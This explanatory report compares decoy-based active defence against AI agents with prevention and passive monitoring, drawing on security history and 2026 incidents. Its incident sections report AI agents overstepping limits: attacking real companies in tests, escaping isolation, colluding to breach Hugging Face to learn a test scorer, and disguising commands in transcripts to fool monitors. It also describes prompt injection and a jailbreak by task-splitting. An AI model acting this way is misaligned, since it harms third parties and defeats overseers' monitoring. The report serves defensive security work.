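# Active defence against AI agents: how tripwires and traps compare with prevention and passive detection

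## What do prevention, passive detection and active defence mean?

Active defence, in computer security, means changing what an intruder encounters inside a system so that the intruder reveals itself, loses time or stops. For example, a company might leave a false password in a file that no employee has reason to open, and set an alarm to go off when somebody tries the password. Defenders have used such tricks since the 1980s, and can now try them on a new kind of intruder, the AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing actions, using software tools and reading the results.

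Most security work is prevention or passive detection rather than active defence. Prevention removes or blocks a way in. Examples include patching a known flaw, giving each account only the rights its work requires (least privilege), dividing a network so that one machine cannot reach the rest (segmentation), and confining a program to a closed-off environment (sandboxing). Passive detection means monitoring ordinary activity for signs of intruders, using sources such as logs and network traffic, without altering anything the intruders encounter.

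Active defence works mostly through decoys, false resources that a defender plants for an intruder to find. A honeypot is a decoy system or service that has no legitimate users and that the defender watches closely. A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a false password. A tarpit accepts a connection and then keeps the other side waiting. The security researcher Lance Spitzner defined a honeypot in *Honeypots* (2003) as a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource". Any contact with a honeypot is therefore suspect, and a defender might see ten alerts a day where other tools raise ten thousand. However, a honeypot can't detect an intruder who never touches it.

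A decoy can serve as a tripwire, a trap or both. A tripwire raises an alert when an intruder touches it. A trap, which can also be a piece of planted text, is meant to slow, divert or halt the intruder. A tripwire needs only one touch, so it succeeds even if the intruder recognises it a second later, but a trap has to keep working for as long as the defender wants the delay.

### How an AI agent works

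An agent combines a model with software called a harness. The model takes in text and produces more text, but it cannot open a file or log in to anything on its own. The harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools, such as one that runs commands and one that fetches web pages. The model writes out which tool to use and with what input. The harness runs the tool and adds the output to the text so far, which the model then uses to choose its next action. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit that the operator set.

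The model therefore learns about the system only from what its tools return. File names, error messages and old code comments all join the same running text as the operator's instructions. Developers train models to put the operator's instructions first, and harnesses mark where each piece of text came from, but the separation is imperfect. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows that text instead of its operator. The technique is best known as an attack. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction for the recipient's AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

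A defender can use the same opening, because the defender owns the files and so writes part of what an attacking agent reads. Some planted text works without any flaw in the model. An agent plans from what it finds, so a false administrator password in a settings file looks like progress towards its goal. Other planted text is meant to make the model stop, either by instructing it to or by including material on a subject that its developer trained it to refuse. False passwords should work on any person or program that searches for passwords. Planted instructions depend on the particular model and harness, and may stop working when either is updated.

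*Defensive Computer-Security Deception Operations*, Yuill's doctoral dissertation about human hackers, defines deception as planned action that misleads them into doing, or not doing, specific things that help the defence. This definition depends on what the intruder does next, so it applies equally to software, and a defender doesn't need to settle whether a model "believes" a decoy.

### One intrusion, step by step

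In an invented example, a developer at a small software company accidentally publishes an access key, roughly a username and password for a cloud service, in a public code repository. The key only allows its holder to read some stored files and list some of the company's accounts. Somebody finds it, gives it to an AI agent and sets the agent one goal, to obtain administrator rights.

The agent logs in. Prevention could stop it here if the company's keys expire after an hour or require a second proof of identity. Passive detection could also catch it here, since the provider's log shows the key in use from an unfamiliar address. But developers travel, and automated jobs move between machines, so a monitoring program that raised an alert for every unfamiliar address would raise many false alarms. The decoys have no effect yet because the agent has not touched one.

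Next the agent lists accounts and opens files. Under strict least privilege, most of these requests fail. Monitoring can detect a run of failures, though a misconfigured backup job produces much the same pattern. One of the files was planted by the security team and contains a second access key, labelled "admin". The key opens nothing, but the cloud provider recognises it and records any attempt to use it.

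In its fifth minute the agent tries the planted key. The key grants no access, and the security team receives an alert. The team planted a different key in each location, so it also knows which file the agent has read. The agent then finds a real weakness, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an account can take on temporarily) that gives the developer's login administrator rights. Prevention would have meant correcting that role beforehand. Passive detection could flag that this developer has never used the role, but whether anyone treats that as urgent depends on how many harmless anomalies were flagged that morning.

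In the fourteenth minute the agent, now an administrator, starts deleting backups and copying the customer database. Backups in a separate account that the administrator can't access would survive. Monitoring can detect the attack most easily at this point, but detection is also least useful because the data is already being taken. The planted key gave nine minutes' warning. This interval between the tripwire's alert and the first seriously damaging action is called the lead time, and it helps only if a person or an automatic rule cancels the developer's key within it. A trap would aim to lengthen the lead time. For example, the planted key might open a honeypot full of false servers, or the file might hold text meant to make the model give up. But the decoys might not have helped at all if the agent had found the misconfigured role first.

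The agent in this story belongs to an outsider, so the defender did not choose its model, cannot see its harness and controls only its environment. An organisation's own agents pose a separate threat. Suppose the company runs a coding agent under the same developer's login. A web page that the agent reads might contain an injected instruction to collect passwords. The agent might also misuse access without being attacked. For example, when told to repair a failing job, it might find an administrator key and use it because the key makes the job run. The company is better placed to deal with its own agent because it chose the model, can record every step and can switch the agent off. However, it also has more to lose from a poorly designed trap, because its agents read the same files all day for legitimate work, and text that halts an attacker's model may halt theirs.

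### Where the devices came from

The best-known early case began with passive detection. In 1986 an accounting program at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California could not balance its books because somebody had added an account with no billing address. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Clifford Stoll, an astronomer by training, and his colleagues let the intruder stay while they printed his every keystroke and tried to trace him. Over ten months they watched him attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30. Telephone technicians could trace his calls only as far as a German city, because he never stayed connected for long. So the team wrote bogus memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and set alarms on the files. The intruder found them and read for more than an hour, which gave the technicians time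 to finish the trace. The files were both a tripwire and a trap, but the team already knew about the intruder and needed the files to keep him connected.

Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories was less impressed with his own traps. In January 1991, he recounted in *An Evening with Berferd*, an intruder tried to get the password file from the company's internet gateway through a famous hole in a mail program. Cheswick sent him a fake file whose passwords, once cracked, read "why are you wasting your time". When the intruder, whom he named Berferd, came back, Cheswick spent an evening simulating a slow, badly run computer by hand, inventing a reason for each command that failed. He and his colleagues later built a "Jail", a walled-off file system that contained tempting files and logged every session. They did not find it very convincing, but Berferd spent a lot of time there.

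Cheswick concluded that the Jail "was not worth the effort" because it was too hard to get right and never quite secure. He would have preferred a throwaway machine with real security holes and a separate machine to watch it. He had also hoped that Berferd would spend more time trying to get in than he spent leading Berferd on, but he conceded that Berferd "won that battle" in the long run. The same comparison of the defender's time with the attacker's applies to any trap, and it is less favourable to the defender when the attacker is an AI agent, because the attack takes up machine time rather than a person's.

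Gene Spafford of Purdue University ran a more automated set of defences in about the same years, 1989 to 1993, and described them in *More than passive defense*, a 2011 post on the site of CERIAS, the university's security centre. He planted bait mail files that nobody would touch in normal work. When a file's access time changed, a monitoring program began recording network connections and active processes, and after a few minutes it froze the connections. Another program made a file of a few thousand bytes look gigabytes long to any copying program. When thieves tried to copy it, the transfer never finished, which held the line open for tracing and sometimes filled their disks.

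Tarpits were developed in response to an attack by software. In 2001, while the Code Red worm was scanning the internet for victims, the programmer Tom Liston wrote LaBrea, a program that occupies the unused addresses on a network. As Liston explained in *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea*, it automatically answers a request to connect, so that the worm's machine registers a successful connection, and then ignores everything that follows. The worm waits until its own system times out. One correspondent who tried the idea with another program received connections from about six infected machines a minute, and estimated that he was using up about 15 minutes of the worm's attack time every minute.

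According to its *About Us* page, the Honeynet Project was founded in 1999, and its mission is to learn the tools, tactics and motives behind attacks. Its volunteers set up whole networks of real machines as decoys for intruders to break into. A gateway let traffic in freely but restricted what went out, so that a captured machine could not harm anyone else.

Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word "honeytoken" in a mailing-list discussion in February 2003. Spitzner shared it with a list for honeypot users in *HoneyTokens* (2003) and developed the idea that July in Symantec's *Honeytokens* (2003). A hospital could add a record for a nonexistent patient named John F. Kennedy to its database, and an employee who opened it would probably be snooping. A fake email to the chief financial officer could contain a login for a finance server that is really a honeypot, and using a different password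 in each executive's mailbox would show which mailbox somebody had been reading. Spitzner expected honeytokens to be most useful against insiders, who can already reach the data, as an organisation's own AI agents can. He cautioned that an employee might touch a honeytoken out of confusion, so the defender needs other evidence of intent.

Lenny Zeltser writes in *Reflections Upon Deception-Based Security Tactics* that for some years companies mostly avoided honeypots because of support costs, risk and low perceived value. Commercial decoys then revived, largely to catch intruders moving from machine to machine inside a network. Zeltser, who worked for a company that sold this general kind of deception, also described a forerunner of planting text for AI agents. Some malicious programs check whether they have already infected a computer and quit if they find their own traces, so a defender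 can plant those traces. These programs respond to only a few fixed marks, whereas a language model can respond to almost anything written in words, which gives the defender far more to try but makes the result much harder to predict.

### Other meanings of "active defence"

One of Spafford's decoys was a program named "God", disguised as a tool for taking over the network. On a Purdue machine, it pretended to delete the user's files and reported who was running it. Elsewhere, he wrote, "it was not so benign". The term "active defence" has since covered both behaviours and several others.

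"Active defence" began as a military term, which *Into the Gray Zone*, a 2016 report from George Washington University, traces to American army writing of the 1970s. The report proposes that in computer security the term should cover everything between passive defence and offence, from honeypots and tarpits to taking down networks of hijacked computers, but not hacking back. Its "passive defence" includes firewalls, patching and monitoring, and so combines what this section calls prevention and passive detection. A 2018 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment applied "active defense" to the whole range, including hacking back.

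Governments also define active defence inconsistently. In 2011 the US Department of Defense used "active cyber defense" for a real-time ability to discover, analyse and mitigate threats. *Active Cyber Defense* adopts this definition, which doesn't require decoys. Britain's security strategy for 2016 to 2021, quoted in The IT Law Wiki's *Active cyber defence*, used the term for making networks more robust, which is prevention. In Japan, by contrast, the law behind active cyber defence lets police and the armed forces delete harmful programs from a suspected attacker's servers, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026). Japan's cabinet decided in March 2026 to begin operations that October.

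This report uses "active defence" in a narrower sense, close to that of Securosis' *Thoughts on Active Defense, Intrusion Deception, and Counterstrikes*, to mean altering the environment to frustrate and identify attackers "without engaging in offensive attacks yourself". It includes decoys and planted text on the defender's own systems but excludes hack-back (gaining access to the attacker's machine or running code there), which has its own legal problems.

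## How far do prevention and passive monitoring get against AI agents?

Closing an attack path blocks it for every attacker, whether a person, a worm or an AI agent. A cancelled password is useless to anyone who finds it, whereas a decoy works only if the defender has guessed where an intruder will look. Prevention also doesn't require anyone to respond. In the hypothetical intrusion described earlier, correcting the role's permissions beforehand would have spared the security team from having to act on an alert within nine minutes.

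Some of the real break-ins of 2026 support the case for prevention, even though the attacking models were very capable. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had got into real companies' systems during security tests. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos points out in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the models relied on weak passwords, services that required no login, an exposed debugging page and reused credentials, and used no previously unknown flaw. He writes of human and AI attackers that "the controls that stop one stop the other". Sophos sells such controls, but Anthropic's own account of the techniques agrees with his.

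### Closing the way in

Least privilege matters especially for an organisation's own agents, which hold valid logins from the start. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an arrangement in which the user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), which receives a separate token for a single session. The user's credentials never enter the virtual machine, so they can't leak from it through an injected instruction, a careless user or a shortcut that the model finds by itself.

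After one of the 2026 incidents, Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advised organisations to segment their internal clusters (groups of machines that one system manages) so that credentials stolen from one machine give only limited access elsewhere. Within minutes, an agent can try a stolen credential on every system it can reach, so the damage depends largely on how many systems that is.

Sandboxing can replace some human supervision. Anthropic's coding agent originally asked its user for permission before every file change, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write inside its working folder and blocks the network by default, which cut the requests by 84%. Sandboxes also help against outsiders. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused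 by OpenAI agents* recommends one for any service that processes strangers' files. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had no adequate sandbox around such a service when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026.

Patching has become more urgent because an agent can adapt a published description of a flaw to the machine it is attacking, a job that used to need a specialist.

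All these measures set a hard limit on what an agent can do, whereas training a model to behave well only makes bad actions less likely. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs, because the request came from its own user and nothing about it looked like an injection. Blocking outgoing connections or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach would have prevented the theft in every run.

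### Where prevention runs out

AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws more than their repair. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so defenders who patch the right ones first can fix most of the others later. But that share has held steady while the total doubled, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

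Flaws can remain exploitable after they are found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. About 4% therefore had a fix, and every organisation running the software would still have to install it. No patch exists for a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and OpenAI's agents found and used several such flaws in the summer of 2026.

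Defenders also have to leave some paths open. Hugging Face's business is to process datasets that strangers upload. Anthropic's desktop agent has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send a user's documents to somebody else's account at that address. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly", since the data went to an address it allowed. Anthropic has since fixed this, and its engineers now treat each permitted address as permission to use everything that can be done there.

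Small gaps matter more when an attacker is persistent. Suppose each attempt on a system has a one in 10,000 chance of finding an opening. A person who makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of success. An agent that makes 17,600 attempts, roughly the number of actions investigators recovered from the Hugging Face intrusion, has about an 83% chance. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which probably understates the agent's chances, because agents read their error messages and adjust. More attempts don't help against a path that is fully closed, but few organisations can be sure which paths are closed. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that production systems change quickly, and that several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can combine into a gap.

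When prevention fails, it usually does so without raising an alert, as when an intruder uses a forgotten account with too many rights. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies that adopted Anthropic's desktop agent found that their monitoring software could not see inside it, because the virtual machine that confined the agent also kept the software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

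### Watching ordinary activity

Signature detection compares activity with known marks of an attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or an address that criminals use. Its alerts are easy to understand and seldom wrong, but it can only detect marks that somebody has seen before. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face set up no servers of their own and exchanged commands through public file-sharing services and datasets on Hugging Face's own platform, all of which have good reputations. They also encoded the material they took, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding.

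Anomaly detection models normal activity and flags departures from it, so it can catch new techniques. Kaspersky suggests alerts for hundreds of failed logins across four systems within ten minutes, and for an internal machine's credentials being used from outside. However, most of the unusual activity it flags is harmless, and it can miss attacks that look normal. Anthropic observes that once an injected instruction has made a company's own agent send data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call".

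A newer approach looks for behaviour typical of AI agents. An agent pauses between commands, often for a few seconds, while the model writes the next one. A simple script tends to run at a fixed rhythm, while a person makes spelling mistakes and takes breaks. Agents also tend to issue long, well-formed commands that check several things at once, to retry with a correction straight after an error, and to work in many sessions in parallel. An attacker can disguise some of this behaviour, since they can easily add random delays or tell the agent to work slowly.

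Legitimate agents are a bigger problem for this method because they behave the same way as attackers' agents. Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions on its systems in a day, of which 5,000 belong to employees' coding agents and one belongs to an attacker's agent. A detector that recognised AI agents perfectly would raise 5,001 alerts, only one of them useful. Agent-like timing is therefore most informative where no agent should be working, such as in a payroll database that only people use.

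The strongest argument for passive detection is its coverage. In a well-monitored system, every login and connection can leave a record, even if the intruder never touches a decoy. Monitoring also adds no false information that could mislead employees or the company's own agents. And defenders can search old records again when they learn something new. In July 2026, Anthropic reread its logs and found break-ins that dated back to April, which a decoy planted in July could not have detected.

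Elastic, which sells monitoring software, matched its existing rules to each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion and concluded that they already cover those types of behaviour. That is plausible, since the techniques were familiar. But rules that match hostile activity also match some harmless activity, and a comparison made after the attack cannot show how many other alerts would have appeared alongside the important one.

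### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) explains why those other alerts matter so much. How far a defender can trust an alert depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common attacks are among everything it examines (the base rate), and attacks are very rare.

Write H for "this session is hostile" and A for "the detector raises an alert". Bayes' rule gives the probability that a session is hostile once the detector has flagged it:

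P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) / [P(A | H) × P(H) + P(A | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose one of 100,000 sessions is hostile, and a detector flags 95% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will raise 0.95 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The probability that a flagged session is hostile, P(H | A), is therefore 0.95 divided by roughly 1,001, or about 1 in 1,050.

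A better detection rate barely helps. If the detector caught every hostile session, the result would improve only to one in about 1,000. The false positive rate is what counts:

| Share of harmless sessions flagged | False alerts | Chance that an alert is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 1 | about 1 in 2 |

Axelsson's own example assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions that left ten records each. For two-thirds of its alerts to be true, even a detector that caught every hostile record could wrongly flag at most one harmless record in 100,000. A tripwire keeps false alarms low because hardly anybody has an innocent reason to touch it.

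The argument is strong for a single alert, but defenders can combine alerts. In the worked example, an alert multiplies the odds that a session is hostile by 95 (95% divided by 1%). If a second, independent detector with the same error rates also flags the session, the chance that it is hostile rises to about one in 12, and with a third to about 90%. Real detectors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a developer who starts work on an unfamiliar system from a hotel may well trigger all three for the same harmless reason. Still, an agent that makes thousands of noisy attempts gives the defender many more signals to combine than a patient human intruder would.

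AI can also reduce the work of handling false alerts, because a language model can read them much faster than a person. But the model also produces false positives and misses attacks, so it is another detector in the chain and the same rule applies to it. Defenders also have to respond quickly. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, cites an intrusion into a company in which an estimated two weeks of human work took less than ten hours. A team that reached the right alert the following day would have found the intrusion already finished.

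### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used the agent to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Bricklayer, a security vendor, described the model as the operator and the humans as the strategists.

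The group first got past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and telling the model that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Prevention also failed at the organisations that the group entered. Monitoring succeeded at Anthropic rather than at those organisations. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation while it banned accounts and notified the organisations affected.

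Unlike any single victim, Anthropic could see instructions as well as network traffic, and activity against many targets at once. Defenders can't count on a provider seeing an attack, because no provider can monitor an attacker who runs a downloadable model on private machines. Hugging Face at first could not tell whether its intruder was using such a model.

### Claude models in real companies' systems

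The 2026 cases began as tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular, gave Claude models exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but there was one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

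In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the exercise's fictional company. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 had recognised that its own target was real and carried on.

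The remaining case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public registry that it mistook for part of the exercise. The registry's security systems automatically detected and removed the package after about an hour, too late to stop 15 real systems from running it. One was a scanner that a security company used to examine such packages, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

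The testers' isolation failed and nobody checked it. Anthropic says that validating the network connections beforehand, or monitoring the runs as they happened, could have exposed the problem. It found the cases on 23 and 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in its records for about three months. When it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three companies that were entered, and neither had noticed anything. This is a small sample, and Anthropic does not describe the companies' monitoring, but it shows that an agent using basic techniques can enter a real business and leave without setting off an alarm that anybody acts on.

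Anthropic later disclosed a fourth, broadly similar case, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate one on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's test, after the testers had deliberately given it access.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

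OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but from 8 July 2026 they had access to both, and some went looking on Hugging Face for material about the test. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff of the independent evaluator and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

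Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions from the four and a half days between 9 and 13 July. Not all of them took place on its systems. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents were inside the company's infrastructure for about two and a half days, and the company corrected its wording to reflect this. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that most of the actions "failed" and "went nowhere", but the rest gave the agents control of parts of the company's production systems.

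OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged systematic probing of machines on the research network. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and found the agents' message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared server, another alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day by another route.

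An alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. The alert was about agents moving through OpenAI's network. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials that its investigators had found. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection because Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in.

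Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alert shows a failure that the base-rate argument leaves out. The alert was a true positive, and the people who investigated it correctly identified its source. But a security test is expected to produce hostile-looking activity all day, so the correct explanation made the alert seem unimportant. An organisation that lets its own agents probe and repair its systems will face the same difficulty.

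At Hugging Face, prevention failed through ordinary mistakes. noze reports that a setup error gave a shared account administrator rights over several clusters, and that a valid key to the company's private network was stored where the agents could read it. Kaspersky adds that one stored object held 136 keys. The agents went from running code on a single machine to administrator control across several clusters in under 13 hours. Least privilege worked elsewhere. OpenAI describes one agent that obtained a machine's temporary credentials and tried to use them to list the cluster's wider contents and read its secrets, but the system refused both requests.

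Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorted the company's security alerts, and that correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. But the system gave the combined alert too low a priority and failed to "trigger the on-call team, costing precious time in the response", in Hugging Face's words. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) quotes this passage to argue for decoys, which Cox's employer, Tracebit, sells. Kaspersky, which sells monitoring, draws a different lesson from the same events. It says Hugging Face's defences had blocked the agents' attempts for several days, and nobody had treated the rising number of blocked attempts as a reason to investigate.

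The agents were most active on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday, more than a day after they had gained administrator control. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safety systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran a downloadable model on its own machines. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would usually have taken days.

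METR also found that some agents had worked out how to make one command appear in their transcripts while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained successful substitutions, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. The two statements may both be true if the logs accurately recorded the commands that the agents appeared to run. Either way, a monitor is safer with a second record that the agent can't alter, such as the network traffic.

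OpenAI now has other models read its agents' written reasoning during tests, and says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate in hindsight. Only whoever runs the agents can use this method, so Hugging Face could not have read its attackers' reasoning. OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. It is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems as well. An alert from a planted administrator password that no test requires would be harder to dismiss as part of the test.

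## How does a tripwire make an intruder reveal itself?

A planted password raises an alert only if something records every attempt to use it. A tripwire therefore has two parts: the bait that an intruder finds and a monitor that the intruder can't see or switch off. False keys for cloud services work as bait because intruders already look for such keys, as *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) points out. The cloud provider supplies the monitoring, since it already logs most of what anyone does with a key.

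### From a false key to an alert

Thinkst, a company that sells decoys, also gives away decoy access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Its *Canarytokens' new member* (2017) explains how they work. The defender enters an email address and a reminder of where the key will go. Thinkst's software then creates a user with no permissions in an AWS account that Thinkst owns, and returns an access key for that user. The key is genuine, so an intruder normally has to try it to find out that it gives no access to anything.

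The defender saves the key where a working one would normally be, such as the credentials file on a developer's laptop. If an AI agent gets onto the laptop and opens the file, nothing happens yet, because the file is ordinary text that nobody monitors. When the agent sends AWS a request with the key, AWS recognises the key and records the request in its activity log, CloudTrail. A filter picks out entries that involve Thinkst's decoy users and passes them to a program that emails the defender. The email gives the network address that the request came from, the software that sent it and the reminder, which in Thinkst's own example is "AWS API keys on Jim's Laptop". An attacker can disguise the address and the software, but the reminder still shows that somebody has read Jim's credentials file.

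A decoy key can show where an intruder found it only if each location has its own key. Tracebit's *Deploying Effective Canary AWS Credentials* recommends including the machine's name in the decoy user's name, so that it appears in the log. It also recommends explicitly denying the decoy user all permissions, because a permission granted elsewhere in the account could otherwise give the key real access.

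Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes an attack on the software company in April 2025. The attacker exploited a flaw in an automated workflow and copied a set of stored secrets, which included false AWS keys. The attacker then tested whether the secrets worked using a program called TruffleHog, which sent AWS a request to identify the keys' owner, and this request set off an alert. Grafana had planted keys for the whole organisation and separate ones for individual code repositories, so the alert also showed where the attacker had got in. The company says it contained the intrusion within minutes and that the attacker never reached its production systems. An AI agent that tests each key it finds would set off the same alert.

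The alert can be slow, however. Thinkst warns customers that Amazon's logging may delay it by 2 to 30 minutes. A 20-minute delay would have been longer than the nine minutes of warning in the invented intrusion described earlier. Grafana describes its own alert as immediate, which suggests that delays vary widely. A defender can measure the delay by setting off a few keys on purpose.

The log also has gaps. Tracebit notes that CloudTrail doesn't record every kind of request, and that it records the reading of stored files only if the account's owner has turned that on. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a second check. AWS separately records when each long-term key was last used, and Thinkst sends an alert if that time is later than anything in the log. Temporary keys have no such record, but they last 36 hours at most, so an alert from one means it was stolen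 within that period, whereas a long-term key planted two years ago could have been stolen at any time since.

### Reading and using

The false key raises an alert when somebody uses it. Other decoys raise one as soon as somebody opens them, which gives an earlier warning. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes decoy storage folders, database tables and stored secrets that sit inside the defender's cloud account and send an alert when an intruder interacts with them.

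Documents are harder to monitor. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, put hidden "beacons" in Word and PDF files. When opened, the Word file fetched an invisible image from the defender's server, and the PDF ran a short script. The beacons mostly worked on Windows but worked less well on Mac and Linux, where other programs opened the files. They would probably also miss many AI agents, which tend to extract a document's text with command-line tools that load no images and run no scripts.

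Ben Salem (2012), in *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, monitored the computer instead of the document. Whenever an application opened a file, her program checked it for a hidden code that only someone with a secret key could have computed. If it found the code, which marked decoys, it raised an alert, whether the intruder was reading, copying or compressing the file.

Ben Salem also explains that opening a decoy is good evidence of a thief using someone else's account, because the account's owner knows which files are false and has no reason to touch them. An employee with legitimate access may open a decoy innocently, so the evidence comes only when the employee takes the information away or uses it. The same applies to an organisation's own AI agents. A coding agent looking for one setting may read every file in a folder, decoys included, but it has no reason to log in with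 a key it found on the way. Backup programs and virus scanners read everything too. Alerts on reading are therefore best kept for places where nobody should be looking, with alerts on use in shared folders.

An alarm that goes off only when an intruder uses the bait catches fewer intruders. Bowen and colleagues posted login details for their honeypots on internet forums, as if a careless novice had given them away, and 20 people logged in during the first week. Almost all of them viewed the decoys among their first few files, but only five visitors set off an alarm by using the false credentials inside. Some of the others were probably just curious, so we can't tell from the experiment what share of real thieves would have read the files without using the credentials.

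### What makes a good decoy

Bowen and colleagues also set out the properties that a decoy should have and gave most of them a formal test. Put in words, they are:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Believable | An intruder who sees a decoy and a real document can do no better than guess which is which |
| Enticing | The intruder is as likely to choose the decoy as a document it actually wants |
| Conspicuous | The intruder can reach the decoy in a few steps |
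| Detectable | Touching the decoy reliably raises an alert |
| Variable | Knowing all the earlier decoys doesn't help the intruder to spot the next one |
| Non-interfering | Legitimate users can get at their real documents as easily as before |
| Differentiable | Legitimate users can always tell the decoy from a real document |

Ben Salem adds that a decoy may have a limited shelf life. For example, few thieves would want a tax return from six years ago.

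Bowen and colleagues suggest that enticement may matter more than believability when opening the file is enough to raise an alert. The defender already knows about the intrusion by the time the intruder has read the contents and found them unconvincing. A false key needs to be more believable, because an intruder who doubts it may never try it.

A decoy can be believable to an intruder and obvious to its owner only if the owner knows something the intruder doesn't. In one of Ben Salem's studies, a participant named a decoy "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf". He knew nobody called Sylvia, so he would never open it by mistake, but a stranger could not know that. An AI agent could weaken this protection, since it can read years of a person's email in minutes and might notice that no Sylvia appears in it. A company's own agents may also not know that the file is a decoy unless somebody tells them.

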